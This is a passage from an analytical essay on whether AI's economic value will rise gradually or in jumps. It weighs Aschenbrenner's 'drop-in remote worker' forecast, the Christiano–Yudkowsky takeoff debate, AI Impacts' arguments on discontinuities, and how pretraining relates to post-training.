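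He expected the next gains to come from giving models the background that a new employee picks up, letting them work on a problem for much longer, and teaching them to use a computer as a person does. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker", which could join a firm and do any job that a person can do from home. It would need little of the tedious integration work that earlier models would require. He thought it might well arrive before firms had finished adapting to those earlier models, so that economic value would rise somewhat discontinuously.

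Slow adaptation to today's AI can make the jump in gains from a later system larger. Suppose a firm would gain 10 from today's AI assistant after a four-year redesign. Two and a half years in, a drop-in AI worker becomes available that takes six months to install and brings a gain of 40. The firm's gain jumps from 0 to 40 at the end of year three. If the redesign had taken only one year, the firm would already have been gaining 10, and the jump would have been 30. Managers who expect the better model may also put off the redesign, much as factory owners waited for their old engines to wear out.

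Aschenbrenner and the Princeton researchers agree that firms adapt slowly to models like those of 2024, but disagree about whether a later model can remove the need to adapt. In his keynote, Narayanan cites electricity as a warning, because the attempt to use it as a drop-in replacement for steam "did not work".

But the replacement failed to bring large gains mainly because power was a small part of a factory's costs. Wages are often a large part of a firm's costs. If a firm spends 40 percent of its budget on staff who work at computers, and AI does half of their work at a tenth of the cost, the firm saves 18 percent of its total costs without reorganizing anything. The history of the motor gives little reason to think a true drop-in worker would disappoint. It is better evidence about AI that can do only part of a job, since somebody then has to rearrange the rest.

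Part of Aschenbrenner's technical forecast came true quickly. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct themselves, and OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. But the early gain was smaller than he had speculated. He thought 10,000 times more thinking might be worth 1,000 times more pretraining compute. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, which used 10 to 20 times more tokens, would have been worth about 6 to 9 times more compute. Ho and Berg's estimates imply about 3 times.

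*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article that credits Aschenbrenner with several other correct predictions, including enormous spending on AI infrastructure, trouble for traditional software firms, and models that outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. None of these predictions tests his claim about a jump in economic value.

His newer forecasts are bolder. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in an investor letter of 24 November 2026, he predicted about three years of AI progress in 2027 alone. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Nemški genij pri UI izgubil 30 milijard dolarjev* (2026) reports a different figure from his *New Yorker* interview, a speed-up of five to ten times. It adds that he expects economic growth above 10 percent a year, and that his investment fund's largest holding is in Anthropic. He stands to profit if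 investors believe him. Even if he is right about faster research, his growth forecast also requires firms to use the resulting models quickly.

### Does competition smooth the gains?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument against a sudden jump. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely useful AI system, someone will probably build a slightly less useful one, and people will already be using it. He argued that many companies want such systems, so they will pay to develop each improvement as soon as it is worthwhile. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

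Christiano called this a "slow" takeoff, but doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. He disagrees with people who expect a sudden leap over the shape of the change, but he does not share Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that the time between AI's first large effects and an unrecognizable world is more likely to be years than decades, and might be months.

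The Eliezer of that title is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who debated Christiano at length in 2021. Yudkowsky doubts that companies and investors spot opportunities well enough to make progress smooth. An important idea may be available for years before anyone recognizes it. He also points to human evolution, in which a fairly small change from other apes produced a species with far more power over the world. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares focus less on how suddenly superhuman AI would arrive than on whether anyone could control it.

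During the debate, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8 percent. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores at that standard. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since he had given the outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, but it bears more on the speed of progress than on whether progress comes in leaps.

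AI Impacts explains the economic side of the smoothing argument with an example about guns. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second, and existing guns reach 100. Makers will try to reach 500 even if the better gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed may then jump, but the price rises too, so value for money hardly changes. AI Impacts acknowledges that this argument is theoretical and has little evidence behind it, although nuclear weapons seem to fit.

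The argument is weaker for software. Most of the cost of a better model comes before its release, and serving each extra user costs relatively little. If several companies develop similar models, competition pushes prices towards the cost of running them, and customers receive most of the benefit. Heavy spending in advance may make the improvement arrive sooner, but it does not necessarily cancel customers' gain when the model is released.

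Smoothing also requires companies to know about the gain. Imagine ten known improvements, each worth 5 points of ability and each costing twice as much as the one before. If developers' budgets double every year, they can afford one more improvement each year, and ability rises by 5 points a year. Now add an eleventh improvement, also worth 5 points, that costs nothing but that nobody has thought of yet. In the year someone thinks of it, ability rises by 10 points. A very large jump would require an overlooked idea worth many ordinary ones.

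After OpenAI showed that reasoning training worked, its competitors released their own reasoning models within months, and companies increased their spending on the method until it was no longer cheap. Chain-of-thought prompting and the two settings that tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 were free, but their gains went unrealized until somebody noticed them. Competition seems to have limited the size of unnoticed gains, at least on general measures of ability. The largest of these gains on a broad index came from reasoning training and was worth about a year of progress.

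People can also see where a gain probably lies without knowing how to get it. Aschenbrenner publicly described the likely benefits of longer reasoning before o1-preview was released, and OpenAI was already working on it, yet the improvement still reached the public in one step.

Programmers' experience at the end of 2025 suggests that gradual improvement can also produce abrupt gains. *November Inflection*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, quotes Simon Willison's view that models had improved step by step until they crossed an "invisible capability line" and could suddenly solve much harder coding problems. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), said that coding agents basically did not work before December 2025 and basically had worked since. AI developers knew that better agents would be valuable and were competing to build them,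 but users still experienced the change as sudden.

The change may have seemed sudden partly because of when people tried the tools. *November Inflection* mentions that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try the new ones. They may have compared the December models with ones they had last used months earlier. The number of software releases has also risen much less than the amount of code, so the change was more abrupt for programmers than for their customers.

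### Would advanced AI be an exception?

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a large discontinuity around the arrival of artificial general intelligence and found none of them convincing, though it treats the question as open. It reasons partly that large jumps are rare in technology generally. A higher base rate would not change this reasoning much. If 24 percent of technologies have a big jump at some time, as Sempere estimated, a given technology still has only about a 2.4 percent chance of having one in a particular tenth of its history, unless there is a special reason to expect it there.

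One possible reason is that skills develop unevenly. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could jump when such cars become common. Transatlantic flight followed this pattern, because aircraft speed did not help with the crossing until planes had enough range to make it. AI Impacts replies that people can often supply the missing skill in the meantime. For example, drivers used computer navigation long before cars could drive themselves. But a driver cannot use a computer's quick reactions while steering by hand. AI's gains should therefore be most gradual in work that a person and a model can easily share.

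Another possible threshold is the point at which AI can compete with people, since its value might rise sharply as it goes from slightly worse than a human worker to slightly better. AI Impacts answers that people differ widely in skill and jobs contain many tasks, so AI would overtake different people at different tasks over a long period. It makes an exception for cases where an employer must choose between a person and a machine. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker is such a case, so the strength of this reply depends on how often firms can divide a job between a person and an AI.

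Developers can also copy an advanced system cheaply, but this does not guarantee a jump, because copying spreads an improvement quickly without making it larger. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player, which millions of people can install at once but which replaces a slightly worse player on each machine. Easy copying does remove one cause of the old delay, since nobody could quickly copy a well-designed factory.

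AI Impacts responds to Yudkowsky's example of human evolution by noting that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so those abilities could appear suddenly as by-products. Developers deliberately pursue such abilities in AI, so they should find weaker versions first. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to the individual brain.

The hardest case to judge is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Years before models did much of the programming at AI companies, AI Impacts observed that such loops are common but rarely run fast enough to dominate everything else, and asked for a specific reason to think this one would. Aschenbrenner now says the loop has started, while Narayanan argues that the main bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. A faster loop would produce better models sooner, but it would shorten customers' delay only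 if they had to reorganize less to use those models, as they would with a drop-in worker.

### Can the core and the complement be separated?

The laboratory version of the comparison also assumes that the pretrained model and its post-training are separate. That was roughly true of GPT-3, which OpenAI improved almost two years later using less than 2 percent of the original compute. It is less true now that post-training can take a large share of the budget. If post-training costs as much as pretraining, its benefits look more like the return on a second large investment than delayed gains from the first.

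The value of post-training also changes with each new base model. In the chess experiments, models with better pretraining gained more from reinforcement learning, so a method may add much more to the next model than to the current one. A complement can also exist before the base model it improves, as when DeepSeek used the output of an early reasoning model in V3's post-training. The lag between a core invention and its complement is not very meaningful when a company develops both together.

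The same problem partly applies to electric power, because motors and factory design improved together. Still, the first reports of higher output suggest that an early motor could have achieved a lot in a well-planned factory.

Researchers could test the same question in AI by applying the best post-training of 2026 to a pretrained model from 2020. If the old model became nearly as useful as a new one, much of the value was already in the old model before the new post-training. If it improved only slightly, most of the later progress came from better pretraining or from the combination of better pretraining and post-training. Changes to the software around a model are easier to test because the weights stay fixed. Workplace changes are also easier to test, at least in principle, because a customer can keep the same model while it reorganizes its staff.
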